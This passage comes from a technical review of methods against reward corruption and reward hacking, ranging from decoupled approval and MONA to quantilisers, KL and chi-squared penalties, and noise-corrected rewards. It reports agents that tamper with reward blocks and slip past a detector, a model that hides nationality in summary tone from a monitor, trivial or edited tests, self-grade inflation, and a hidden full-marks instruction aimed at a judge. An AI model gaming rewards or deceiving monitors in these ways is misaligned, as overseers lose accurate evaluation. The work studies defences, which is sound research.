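The two approval rows are for policy gradients. With Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, decoupling cut tampering from 26% to 12%. The agent in the last row gains nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6% must be accidental. Decoupled approval therefore did as well as could be expected.

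However, most of the improvement over ordinary training came before decoupling was added. An agent that maximises only the next approval score doesn't walk across the room to reach the blocks, but it grabs them if collecting apples takes it past them. Decoupling removes that remaining incentive.

The penalty failed even though its detector had caught every tampering episode by an agent that had not trained against it. The agent that did train against the detector learned to shift each block a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

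These results come from two training runs per agent and an almost ideal supervisor, a network that had learned from the true rewards. The tampering was also easy to separate from the task. An agent can collect apples without learning what moving the blocks does, and Kumar and colleagues had to place the blocks close enough for agents to discover this. A chatbot has no such separation, because the user it talks to also rates it. A human supervisor would also find it harder to rate actions the agent did not take, because they would have to imagine what would have followed.

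### Removing the incentive to prepare a later reward

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) applies the other ingredient, training without planning ahead, to language models. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The method trains each step on its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later, and never on the rewards from later steps. This removes the incentive to use one step to corrupt the reward for another. The overseer still rates the action that the model took, so MONA does not decouple feedback in the earlier sense.

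In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem, then was rewarded for writing code that passed them. A judge scored the tests for correctness but not for coverage. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, which its code passed without solving the problem. When the model was trained with MONA on the same rewards, its code passed fewer of its own tests but did better on a separate, thorough set. The set-up was somewhat artificial, because a prompt told the model to program badly so that training had room to improve it.

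In another experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right answer. After ordinary training, the model hid the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary, and a monitor did not detect it. After training with MONA, nationality had no effect on the decisions.

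MONA's protection depends on where the approval comes from. Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on outcomes by having a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision and rewarding the summary according to the result. The hidden signal came back because the frozen copy also responded to the summary's tone. Approval has to reflect whether a step looks sensible to the overseer, so a brilliant step that the overseer can't understand earns no credit. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they think monitoring and patching are enough.

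Nobody has yet shown that a realistic overseer is good enough. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) used a small grid world from the original work, in which an agent can block a camera and collect a reward twice. In the original data, agents cheated this way in 91.5% of episodes after ordinary training and in none after MONA with perfect approval. Heath replaced the perfect approval with trained classifiers. The best of the resulting agents never cheated either, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and an agent that can rarely do the task has little chance to cheat. It is unclear whether longer training would bring back the skill, the cheating or both.

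### A tampered channel and a mistaken evaluator

An observed reward can be wrong because something interfered with a correct evaluation, or because the evaluation was wrong to begin with. Kumar and colleagues call feedback secure if it is free of the first fault and accurate if it is free of the second, and they assume accuracy so that they can study security. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* uses "corruption" for both faults, but its theorem about decoupled feedback covers only errors that depend on the state in which the agent receives the feedback. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction for automatic verifiers between the integrity of a check and the adequacy of what it checks.

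Suppose the equipment works in all three rooms, but the person answering the robot's questions wrongly believes that standing in the shower is useful work that deserves a reward of 1. The robot gets the answer 1 whether it asks about the shower from the hall, the kitchen or the shower itself, so the majority vote is also 1. In the theorem's terms, all three states are corrupt, even though no sensor is faulty.

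A coding model that alters its test files is tampering with a channel. Usually each response runs in its own copy of the files, so an edit raises the score of the very response that made it. Decoupling would mean scoring each response in the copy left behind by another, independently drawn response. If a fraction p of responses rewrite the tests so that everything passes, then

average observed reward = p + (1 − p) × true reward

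This is the formula for random flips with a false positive rate of p and a J of 1 − p. Decoupling has turned a systematic error into a random one, and the agent no longer gains by editing the tests. However, an edit that makes the tests accept one particular wrong answer would be self-aggrandising, and the agent would gain from it once enough responses gave that answer.

Developers can more simply do the scoring in a safe state. The method in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) keeps the tests in a separate sandbox and copies over only the files the task should produce. It identifies those files by running a reference solution and recording which files change. If the model edits the tests in its own workspace, those edits don't affect its score.

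A model controls its feedback channel most directly when it grades itself. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to do a task and then grade their own answers. When the grade was the reward, Llama's grades for its summaries rose to about 0.95 while their measured quality stayed near 0.05. When the reward came only from an external measure, the gap between grade and quality on summaries was about 0.55, compared with 0.92 when the grade was the reward. Separating the grade from the reward removed the incentive to inflate grades but did not make them accurate. Some of the remaining gap may come from the quality measure, which counts words shared with a reference summary, so even a good summary rarely scores near 1.

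A judge fooled by the text it reads is a mistaken evaluator. If a language model used as a judge gives high marks to a wrong proof because it sounds confident, it will do so in any sandbox and after any action by the trained model. Drawing the query separately from the action doesn't help, because the error depends on the query. MONA doesn't remove the incentive to fool the judge, since writing a persuasive response takes only one step. Farquhar and colleagues say the same of flattering the user and hard-coding the expected test outputs. Asking several judges helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes.

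Decoupling can correct a false score only if the same response would not get that score when evaluated somewhere else. For example, a response might contain a hidden instruction telling the judge to award full marks. If the instruction affects only that response's score, decoupling does not help, even though most people would call the instruction tampering. If the instruction stays in the judge's memory and raises every later score, decoupling can cancel the effect.

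Programs that check results can be mistaken evaluators too. Abrich (2026, *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*) edited correct runs of software tasks to add an action nobody had asked for. The checker for WorkArena forms, called once after submission, passed all 36 runs that filled in an extra field. In two kinds of AppWorld task, the tests passed all six runs that wrote the same record twice. No run had interfered with the checkers, so isolating them would not have changed these results. For each of the two kinds of AppWorld task, Abrich added a check that counts the records. These checks rejected all six runs with duplicates and still passed every correct run.

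## Limiting how hard the observed reward is optimised

Cross-checking needs feedback that many agents can't get. Everitt and colleagues' second remedy uses only the ordinary observed reward, but the agent doesn't fully maximise it. Several common methods for training language models also limit how hard the model optimises its reward.

### Choosing at random among the high-scoring options

Jessica Taylor introduced quantilising in a 2016 workshop paper, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) summarised in *New paper* (2015). A quantiliser starts from a base distribution over actions, such as the probability that a person would take each one. It ranks the actions by observed reward and picks at random from, say, the top 10%, in proportion to their base probabilities.

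The quantiliser makes no action more than ten times as likely as it is in the base distribution. Its expected harm is therefore at most ten times that of acting from the base distribution, whichever actions are harmful. If a person would step into the shower once in 1,000 steps, the quantiliser does so at most once in 100, while a maximiser does so every time. Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same limit on harm earns more observed reward.

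The version by Everitt and colleagues randomises over states and needs no base distribution. The agent wanders until it has visited every state, picks one uniformly at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. Suppose there are S states, all of them risky, and at most q are corrupt. The bound on regret also uses the earlier condition that good states are plentiful:

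1. At least (1 − δ)S states are truly worth δ or more. Corruption may hide some of them, but every hidden state uses up one of the q corrupt states, which leaves fewer to lure the agent.
2. The agent therefore picks a falsely attractive state with probability at most q / ((1 − δ)S).
3. Otherwise it earns at least δ per step, so its expected true reward per step is at least δ × (1 − q / ((1 − δ)S)).
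4. This is largest when δ = 1 − √(q/S), where it equals (1 − √(q/S))². No policy can earn more than 1 per step, so

regret per step ≤ 1 − (1 − √(q/S))²

| Corrupt states | Best threshold δ | Bound on regret per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.06 |
| 2 in 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.09 |
| 1 in 25 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| 2 in 10 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

With two corrupt states, the reward maximiser and the Bayesian agent could lose 0.9 per step if there are ten states in total, and 0.999 if there are 1,000. In the ten-state example, state 10 was really worth 0.1. A quantiliser with a threshold of 0.55 picks one of states 6 to 10, so its expected true reward is (0.6 + 0.7 + 0.8 + 0.9 + 0.1) / 5 = 0.62, which is 0.38 less per step than the hidden best state gives.

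### Why the kind of randomness matters

Choosing at random helps only because reward-seeking agents are drawn to corrupt states, and it would gain nothing if corruption struck states at random. Everitt and colleagues compare this to Quicksort, a sorting algorithm that is fast on most inputs and slow on a few. Shuffling the input first ensures that no input is reliably slow. Similarly, an agent that picks at random among many good states won't reliably land in a corrupt one, wherever the corrupt states are placed.

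Common learning algorithms already include a less useful kind of randomness. An ε-greedy agent takes the action it rates highest, except on a small fraction ε of steps, when it picks any action at random. A softmax agent gives every action some probability, with higher-rated actions more likely. In the earlier example, nine of the robot's ten actions lead to the shower and one leads to the kitchen. Either type of agent would rate the nine above the one, so however random it is, it reaches the kitchen on at most a tenth of its steps and gets a true reward of at most 0.08 per step. An agent that quantilises over states chooses between the two rooms instead, and has an expected true reward of 0.4.

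Taylor's version would also fail here if its base distribution were uniform over the ten actions, because every action in the top half leads to the shower. Its guarantee is only relative to the base distribution, under which the agent already spends nine steps in ten in the shower.

When the agent can't stay in one state and keep collecting reward, it has to choose among policies. Everitt and colleagues give each policy its own separate set of states that supply its reward, and favour policies with larger sets. Choosing uniformly among high-scoring policies doesn't work, because many of them may collect their reward from the same corrupt state. The resulting bound for the set-based method can be weak, since an agent that spends most of its time travelling gets little reward from any one state. They describe this general agent as unsuitable for practical use.

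### The gridworld experiment

Everitt and colleagues compared the simple quantiliser with ε-greedy and softmax versions of Q-learning on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles, each worth 0.9, and empty tiles worth 0.1. Each agent had 100 runs of a million steps. The table gives the average true reward, with the standard deviation across runs for the quantilisers. The last row gives the expected true reward from choosing uniformly at random among the goal tiles and the corrupt tile.

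| Agent | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, ε-greedy | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Q-learning, softmax | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 ± 0.35 | 0.59 ± 0.43 | 0.74 ± 0.35 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.5 | 0.13 ± 0.27 | 0.62 ± 0.42 | 0.67 ± 0.39 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 ± 0.18 | 0.50 ± 0.45 | 0.77 ± 0.32 |
| Equal choice (calculated) | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

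The ε-greedy agent's observed reward was high, at about 0.92. The quantilisers' observed reward was similar (0.84 to 0.98), but they usually earned far more true reward. Their true reward varies widely between runs because each run depends on a single draw. An agent that picks a goal tile earns about 0.9 per step, while one that picks the corrupt tile earns nothing for the rest of the run.

With one goal tile the results are poor, and there are too few good states for the theory to guarantee anything better. The bound of 0.36 for one corrupt state in 25 requires at least five tiles worth 0.8 or more, so even the grid with four goal tiles has one too few. But the shortage of good tiles doesn't explain why the first column drops from 0.38 to 0.05. All three thresholds admit the same tiles, since every tile gives either 0.1 or at least 0.9, and choosing equally among the admitted tiles would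 average 0.45. The drop may come from how the agents explored.

### Quantilising human demonstrations

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) used people's behaviour as the base distribution. The quantilisers learned to imitate only the highest-scoring demonstrations. In one of three tasks, the agent had to drive a car out of a valley but was rewarded for being far to the right. In another, it had to hop forward but was rewarded for leaning. The third was a pinball game in which a player can score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers.

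Ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the reward in all three tasks, and the quantilisers earned more true reward. Only the strictest quantiliser in the hopping task, which imitated the top 1% of demonstrations, did substantially better than plain imitation of all of them. In the other two tasks, quantilising did somewhat worse than plain imitation. Carey reports in the abstract that quantilising outperforms the baselines, which is more favourable than these results support.

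Taylor's guarantee covers cases where the observed reward overstates an action's value. Suppose instead that half of a person's actions have a hidden value of +100 and half have −100. If the top tenth by observed reward contains only actions with a hidden value of −100, the quantiliser loses 100 per action, although the person loses nothing on average. Carey proved that when hidden values can be arbitrarily large in both directions, only imitation has any guarantee. In the experiments, though, quantilising did best in the hopping task, where it had no guarantee, even though it had one in pinball.

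### Best-of-n sampling

A language model's own distribution over responses can serve as the base. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n responses and a program keeps the one with the highest score. No response becomes more than n times as likely as it was under the original model, so the expected harm is at most n times as large.

If one response in 1,000 fools the judge into giving the top score, the program selects such a response about 1.6% of the time with n = 16, about 63% of the time with n = 1,000, and almost always with n = 10,000. Keeping n small therefore gives protection, but reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit and can make a rare response common.

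If the scores are only 0 and 1, increasing n doesn't help once at least one response passes, because every passing response gets the same score. The earlier verifier accepted 80 correct and 90 wrong responses out of 1,000. An accepted response is therefore correct 47% of the time, compared with 10% without selection, and drawing more samples doesn't raise that 47%.

The limit also has to apply to whole responses rather than to each step. If a quantiliser picks each of 20 successive steps from its top 10%, some sequences of steps can become 10²⁰ times more likely than in the base distribution. MIRI lists repeated decisions among the situations that ordinary quantilisers handle badly.

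### Stopping early

Training usually changes a policy gradually, so one can also stop it before the true reward starts to fall. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) studies when that helps. Goodhart's law is the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In small simulated environments with randomly generated reward functions, the true reward peaked and then fell in 19.3% of experiments.

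The explanation is geometric. As in the theorem on hackable rewards, every reward function defines a direction in the space of visit counts. Training moves the policy's visit counts in the direction of the observed reward until they reach the edge of what any policy can achieve, then along that edge. After this change of direction, the true reward may fall.

A variant of the house robot example, in which the hall is worth nothing, shows this. The observed rewards are 0 for the hall, 0.8 for the kitchen and 1 for the shower. The true rewards are the same, except that the shower's is 0. The robot starts by choosing each room a third of the time.

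| Stage of training | Hall | Kitchen | Shower | Observed reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| The hall is used up | 0% | 44% | 56% | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| End | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1 | 0 |

At first, both attractive rooms gain what the hall loses. After that, the shower can gain only what the kitchen loses.

Karwowski and colleagues measure the distance between two reward functions by the angle between their directions. The angle is 0° if they rank all policies identically and 180° if they rank them in opposite orders. If the designer knows that the angle between observed and true reward is at most θ, the rule is to stop when

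observed reward gained per unit of movement < sin θ × the greatest possible rate

A step at an angle φ to the observed reward increases that reward at cos φ times the greatest possible rate. The bound allows a true reward at an angle of φ + θ to the step, and the step would lower that true reward if φ + θ exceeds 90°, or equivalently if cos φ < sin θ. In the example, θ is about 71°, so the robot should stop once the rate falls below 95% of the greatest. On the second stretch the rate is only 19% of the greatest, so the rule stops training exactly at the peak.

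A bound below 90° on the angle between the observed and true rewards is the kind of assumption that the impossibility theorem shows is needed. The mirrored true rewards R and 1 − R lie 180° apart, so at most one of them can be within that bound of the observed reward. In the original apartment, however, where the hall is worth 0.3, the angle is about 98°, so even the first step of optimisation lowers the true reward, and no later stopping point is better than not starting.

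The rule prevented every drop in the experiments, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops optimisation as soon as any allowed true reward might fall. Even at its peak, the robot above spends more than half its time in the shower. The rule also requires an estimate of the angle, and if that estimate is too low, the rule may no longer prevent drops. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements of the true reward.

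### Why a KL penalty can fail

Developers of language models more often use a KL penalty, which subtracts from the reward β times the trained policy π's KL divergence from the reference policy π₀. This divergence is the average of log(π / π₀) over the trained policy's responses. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty may give no protection if the reward errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of large errors falls with their size more slowly than any exponential.

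Suppose a response from the reference model has a 1/t³ chance of having its reward inflated by more than t. A policy can raise that chance to 10/t, which adds at least about 10 to its average reward. The policy's KL divergence from the reference model is then about 0.15 for t = 1,000 and about 0.0003 for t = 1,000,000, with no smaller gain in reward. The policy behaves almost exactly like the reference model but very occasionally produces a response with a hugely inflated reward. As the divergence shrinks to zero, the observed reward can grow without limit while the true reward gets no better than the reference model's. If the chance of an error above t were e⁻ᵗ instead, raising it to 10/t would require a divergence of about 10, however large t was.

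If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, weakening the penalty raises the true reward, without limit if the true reward is unbounded. Kwa and colleagues show that independence is essential with a counterexample in which true quality is normally distributed around zero and only mediocre responses have errors, which are large. Selecting for ever higher scores then yields mediocre responses with inflated scores, so true quality returns to its average.

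To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues used Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, to score 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. The scores were approximately normal, which suggests light tails. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. Producing the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would raise the average reward by only about 0.02, with a KL divergence of about 13. Earlier experiments had nevertheless found that quality fell when models optimised a reward model too far, so they suspect that errors in real reward models are not independent of quality.

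Their theorem also proves only that such policies exist, and they think training is unlikely to find them. The failure can't occur when rewards are bounded, which rules it out for a verifier that awards 0 or 1. With such a verifier, the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the probability of every accepted response by the same factor, e^(1/β). If the verifier always gives the same verdict on the same response, the 80 correct and 90 wrong responses it accepts stay in the same proportion, so accuracy can rise to at most 47%, as with best-of-n. Randomly flipped verdicts lead to a different proportion. Without the penalty, the policy could end up producing only wrong responses that pass.

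### A penalty based on correlation

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) explain that designers choose an imperfect reward because it tracks the true one under normal behaviour. In a traffic simulator, for example, average speed is a reasonable stand-in for short journeys because the two go together when people drive normally. The paper therefore assumes only that the observed and true rewards have a positive correlation r on the states and actions that a reference policy visits. Elsewhere the two may differ by any amount. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the observed reward produces a policy with less true reward than the reference policy.

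They replace KL with the chi-squared divergence,

χ² = average of (μ / μ₀ − 1)² under the reference policy

where μ and μ₀ are the shares of time that the trained and the reference policy spend on each combination of state and action. If one measures rewards in standard deviations under the reference policy, the observed reward is r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times an error that is uncorrelated with the true reward. Changing the policy can shift the average of that error by at most √χ². Therefore

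gain in true reward ≥ (gain in observed reward − √(1 − r²) × √χ²) / r

The more closely the two rewards correlate, the weaker the penalty on changing the policy needs to be. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives its strength as σ√(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the two rewards and σ is the standard deviation of the observed reward.

For the verifier that accepts 80 correct and 90 wrong responses, r is about 0.56. Moving all probability onto accepted responses in their original proportions gives √χ² ≈ 2.2. The formula then guarantees an accuracy of at least 30%, and the actual accuracy is 47%. If the policy instead puts all its probability on one wrong response that made up 0.1% of the reference model's output, √χ² is about 32 and the formula no longer guarantees any accuracy.

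The same formula applies to the heavy-tailed example, where √χ² is about 316 for t = 1,000 and about 10,000 for t = 1,000,000. The move that KL barely penalises therefore incurs a prohibitively large penalty.

Comparing visits instead of individual actions matters for agents that take many steps, because small changes in actions can lead to very different states. Laidlaw and colleagues tested both changes in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood glucose regulation, and in training a language model on a learned reward. In every environment, penalising differences in visits gave more true reward than penalising differences in actions. Chi-squared was less sensitive than KL to the strength of the penalty and often reached a higher true reward. The guarantee still depends on r, which someone has to estimate by comparing observed and true rewards on the reference policy's behaviour.

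### Avoiding sharp peaks

Penalties of this kind also hold back improvements that the designer wants. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) points out that the KL penalty slows training and that some recent models have been trained on rule-based rewards without it. The paper's alternative lets the policy move far from the reference model but steers it away from sharp peaks in the observed reward. Sharp peaks are suspect because if two responses are nearly the same in substance and one scores far higher, at least one score is probably wrong.

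The method subtracts γ × ‖∇J‖² from the training objective, where ∇J is the policy gradient and γ sets the strength of the penalty. A large gradient means that a small change in the model's parameters would change its reward a lot. In one experiment, a small Qwen model was trained on school mathematics, and a larger Qwen model with access to the correct answers judged its work. Without this penalty, the gradient grew as the small model learned to fool the judge, and its true accuracy collapsed. Accuracy did not collapse when the penalty was included. Ackermann and colleagues also report better results than with a KL penalty when training on a learned reward model, and less overemphasis on answer format when training on rule-based mathematics rewards.

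The proof assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, which doesn't describe text, and it covers only errors that form sharp peaks. A false reward can also be flat. Once a model always includes the phrase that the verifier in the earlier example wrongly accepts, every response gets a reward of 1, so every advantage is zero and so is the gradient. The penalty then does nothing to move the model away from that phrase.

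## Random flips with known or estimated error rates

The agents above hold back from maximising the observed reward because they don't know what errors it contains. If the errors are random flips with known rates, an agent can correct the rewards so that they are right on average, then maximise them as usual. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* adapts a method for this from research on classifiers that learn from mislabelled data.

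### The surrogate reward

The method starts from the reward confusion matrix C, the table of how likely each observed reward is for each true one. For a verifier that accepts 30% of wrong responses and rejects 10% of correct ones, it is:

| True reward | Observed 0 | Observed 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The agent replaces every observed 1 with some number u and every observed 0 with some number v. These are the surrogate rewards. Their average should equal the true reward in both rows:

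0.7v + 0.3u = 0

0.1v + 0.9u = 1

The solution is u = 0.7 / 0.6 ≈ 1.17 and v = −0.3 / 0.6 = −0.5. A wrong response then earns 0.3 × 1.17 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 − 0.35 = 0 on average, and a correct one earns 0.9 × 1.17 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 1.05 − 0.05 = 1. For rewards of 0 and 1 the general formula is

surrogate reward = (observed reward − false positive rate) / J

where J is 0.6 in the example. No single surrogate reward is correct, since a true reward is never 1.17 or −0.5. Only the average is.

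With more than two rewards, the same equations read C · R̂ = R, where R lists the true rewards and R̂ the surrogate for each observed one. The solution is

R̂ = C⁻¹ · R

which exists as long as the determinant of C is not zero. For continuous rewards, Wang, Liu and Li divide the range into intervals and treat each interval as one reward. Narrower intervals reduce the rounding error but make the matrix larger.

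The formula also works when J is negative. If a sensor reports the opposite of the true reward 70% of the time, J is −0.4, and the formula changes an observed 1 to −0.75 and an observed 0 to 1.75. The corrected rewards still average 1 when the true reward is 1 and 0 when it is 0.

### What the noise costs

Wang, Liu and Li proved that Q-learning with surrogate rewards converges to the optimal action values with probability 1 in any finite MDP, under the usual conditions on the step size. Convergence only requires rewards that are right on average, because Q-learning averages over many updates.

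They also proved a bound, proportional to 1 / det(C)², on the number of samples needed by a version of Q-learning that can try any action in any state at will. With two rewards the determinant is J, so the bound in the example is about 1 / 0.36 ≈ 2.8 times as large as it is for true rewards. At J = 0.1 it is 100 times as large.

Another theorem shows that the variance of the surrogate reward is at least that of the true reward and at most M² × R²ₘₐₓ / det(C)², where M is the number of reward levels and Rₘₐₓ is the largest true reward. The upper bound is loose. It is about 11 in the example, but the two surrogate values are 1/J apart, so the variance can't exceed 1 / (4J²) ≈ 0.69.

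With two reward levels, the flips increase the number of samples an agent needs to tell correct responses from wrong ones, and using the surrogate reward leaves that number unchanged. Dividing by J widens the gap between their average rewards from 0.6 to 1, but it magnifies the random variation by the same factor.

### Why the impossibility theorem does not apply

The no-free-lunch theorem pairs this example with a mirrored environment in which the verifier accepts 90% of wrong responses and 30% of correct ones, so J is −0.6. An agent that knows the confusion matrix, or even just that J is positive, can rule this environment out.

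Wang, Liu and Li say that their results don't contradict the theorem because they assume random noise. But the results depend on the agent knowing the matrix, or being able to estimate it, and on the matrix having an inverse. Randomness alone isn't enough, since the mirrored verifier is just as random as the original. Nor does the noise have to be random, since an agent can perfectly correct a sensor that it knows always reports the opposite.

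The shower sensor fails the last condition. It reads 1 whatever the true reward is, so both rows of its matrix are the same and J is 0. An appendix to the paper allows a separate matrix for each state, but the state with the smallest determinant then sets the sample bound, so a single shower state makes the bound infinite.

### When correction is unnecessary

On average, random flips multiply the true reward by J and add a constant, the false positive rate. A wrong response passes at the false positive rate, and a correct one passes at 1 − false negative rate, which equals the false positive rate plus J. If an action succeeds only some of the time, its success rate takes the place of the true reward. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) explains that adding a constant to the reward or multiplying it by a positive number doesn't change the optimal policies of an MDP that runs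 forever with discounted rewards. The same is true when all episodes have the same length. In these cases, if J is positive, an agent can still find the best policy by maximising the observed reward. This applies to a language model that gets one score per response, because every episode lasts one step.

Flips can change the best policy in three situations. The first is when episodes vary in length, because longer episodes collect the constant more often. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) warns that shifting the reward per step to a positive value can turn a task of reaching a goal into one of avoiding it. Suppose the house robot gets 1 for finishing the dishes, which ends the episode, and 0 for any other step. With the error rates above, finishing at once earns 0.9 on average, while wandering for ten steps without finishing earns 10 × 0.3 = 3. The surrogate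 reward restores these averages to the true values of 1 and 0.

Flips can also reorder average rewards when there are more than two reward levels. Suppose a delivery robot earns 1 for bringing a parcel to the right door, 0.6 for leaving it with a neighbour and 0 for failing. Its scanner records 45% of deliveries to the right door as failures and makes no other mistakes. The robot then earns an average of 0.55 for delivering to the right door, less than the 0.6 for leaving the parcel with a neighbour. No single shift and scaling of the true rewards produces these averages. The matrix inverse turns an observed 1 into 1 / 0.55 ≈ 1.82 and leaves the other rewards unchanged, which brings the average for the right door back to 1.

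Error rates that differ between actions are just as misleading. An action that succeeds half the time and is scored perfectly by the verifier earns an average reward of 0.5. One that succeeds 40% of the time and is scored with the error rates above earns 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.54. The worse action gets the higher average reward even though J is positive for both, and correcting this requires a separate matrix for each action. Rates that differ only between prompts matter less, since a model can't choose its prompts and only has to compare responses to the same one.

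### Estimating the matrix from repeated visits

Usually the agent doesn't know the error rates. Wang, Liu and Li estimate them during training:

1. Store the observed rewards for each combination of state and action.
2. Take the most common reading for each combination as its true reward.
3. Count how often each reading occurs for each of these presumed true rewards, over all combinations together. The frequencies form the estimated matrix.
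4. Compute surrogate rewards from it, and update the estimate as more readings arrive.

If one action gives a reading of 1 on 88 of 100 visits and another does so on 31 of 100, the majority votes are 1 and 0, respectively. Treating these votes as the true rewards gives an estimated false negative rate of 12% and an estimated false positive rate of 31%.

Each majority vote is reliable only with enough visits. With a false positive rate of 30%, the majority of three readings of a worthless action is wrong 22% of the time, and the majority of 15 is wrong 5% of the time. After a single visit, the vote always agrees with the only reading, so the estimated error rates are zero. The need for repeated visits is a serious limitation for language models, which rarely write the same long response twice.

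Majority voting also requires the true reward to be the most common reading. A verifier with a false positive rate of 60% and a false negative rate of 10% has a J of 0.3, which is high enough to learn without correction in a one-step task, but a majority vote would count every wrong response as correct. In the shower example, every reading is the same false reward, so the majority vote is wrong and the estimated error rate is zero.

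Finally, the true reward for each combination must be deterministic. Suppose an action gives a reading of 1 on 70% of visits. The true reward may always be 1, with a sensor that misreads it 30% of the time, or the true reward may be 1 only 70% of the time, with a perfect sensor. The readings have the same distribution in both cases, so no number of visits can distinguish random rewards from sensor errors. If the agent knows that the true reward is deterministic, only the first explanation remains.

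The error rates need not stay constant. In a small test environment, Wang, Liu and Li changed them three times during training, and the estimates tracked the changes because the agent kept only recent readings. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) later applied the correction to language models, and *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) applied it to agents that operate a computer.

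### CartPole and Atari

In the control task CartPole, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. It receives a reward of 1 for every step until the pole falls or 200 steps pass, so the best possible score is 200. Wang, Liu and Li changed a share of these rewards to −1. The table gives average scores for ordinary Q-learning and for dueling DQN, a version that uses a neural network.

| Share of rewards flipped | Algorithm | No correction | Known matrix | Estimated matrix |
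|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Q-learning | 170.0 | 165.8 | 181.9 |
| 10% | Dueling DQN | 187.8 | 181.4 | 185.6 |
| 30% | Q-learning | 134.9 | 149.3 | 161.1 |
| 30% | Dueling DQN | 168.6 | 198.7 | 200.0 |
| 70% | Q-learning | 56.6 | 177.6 | 172.1 |
| 70% | Dueling DQN | 11.8 | 195.2 | 191.3 |

Episode length explains most of this. With 10% flips, each step still earns 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average, so longer episodes earn more and correction changes little. With 70% flips, each step earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, so an uncorrected agent maximizes its observed reward by dropping the pole as soon as possible. Averaging the readings without correcting them hardly helped at the 70% rate, where Q-learning scored 71.1.

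The good scores with an estimated matrix at 70% flips are puzzling. At that rate, the most common observed reward is the false one, so a majority vote should wrongly identify −1 as the true reward. The paper's description of the procedure doesn't explain how the estimates were still correct.

Wang, Liu and Li trained agents on five Atari games with PPO, a policy-gradient method. Correcting the rewards with an estimated matrix of error rates raised the average score by 84.6% at a noise rate of 10%, and by 80.8% at 30%. These figures come from adding up raw scores, which gives high-scoring games more weight. At 30%, Carnival accounted for about 70% of the gain, rising from 920 to 4,094. Phoenix stayed at about 2,600, and Seaquest fell from 409 to 262.

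The estimation method is also hard to apply to Atari games, because the agent almost never sees exactly the same screen twice. The solution was to treat 32 adjacent frames as one state, but if only one of those frames truly scores a point, the vote is likely to count the point as an error.

### Learning without the error rates

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Learning Using Weak Supervision*, avoid estimating the matrix. Their agent subtracts from each observed reward another observed reward, taken from a randomly chosen state and action and multiplied by a constant ξ. When ξ is 1, the false positive rate appears in both terms and cancels. The result, which they call the peer reward, averages

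J × (true reward − average true reward of the random draws)

Q-learning with this reward provably finds the best policy when J is positive, and the number of samples it needs is again of order 1/J². But the peer reward doesn't restore the true zero point, which matters when episodes vary in length. In CartPole, where every step has a true reward of 1, setting ξ to 1 would give every step an average reward of 0. The CartPole experiments used ξ = 0.2.

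The table shows CartPole scores after convergence, averaged over ten runs. An agent with the true rewards scored about 195.

| Share of rewards flipped | No correction | Surrogate reward | Peer reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 185.2 | 183.9 | 198.5 |
| 20% | 168.8 | 165.1 | 195.5 |
| 30% | 177.1 | 192.2 | 174.1 |
| 40% | 185.5 | 179.2 | 191.8 |

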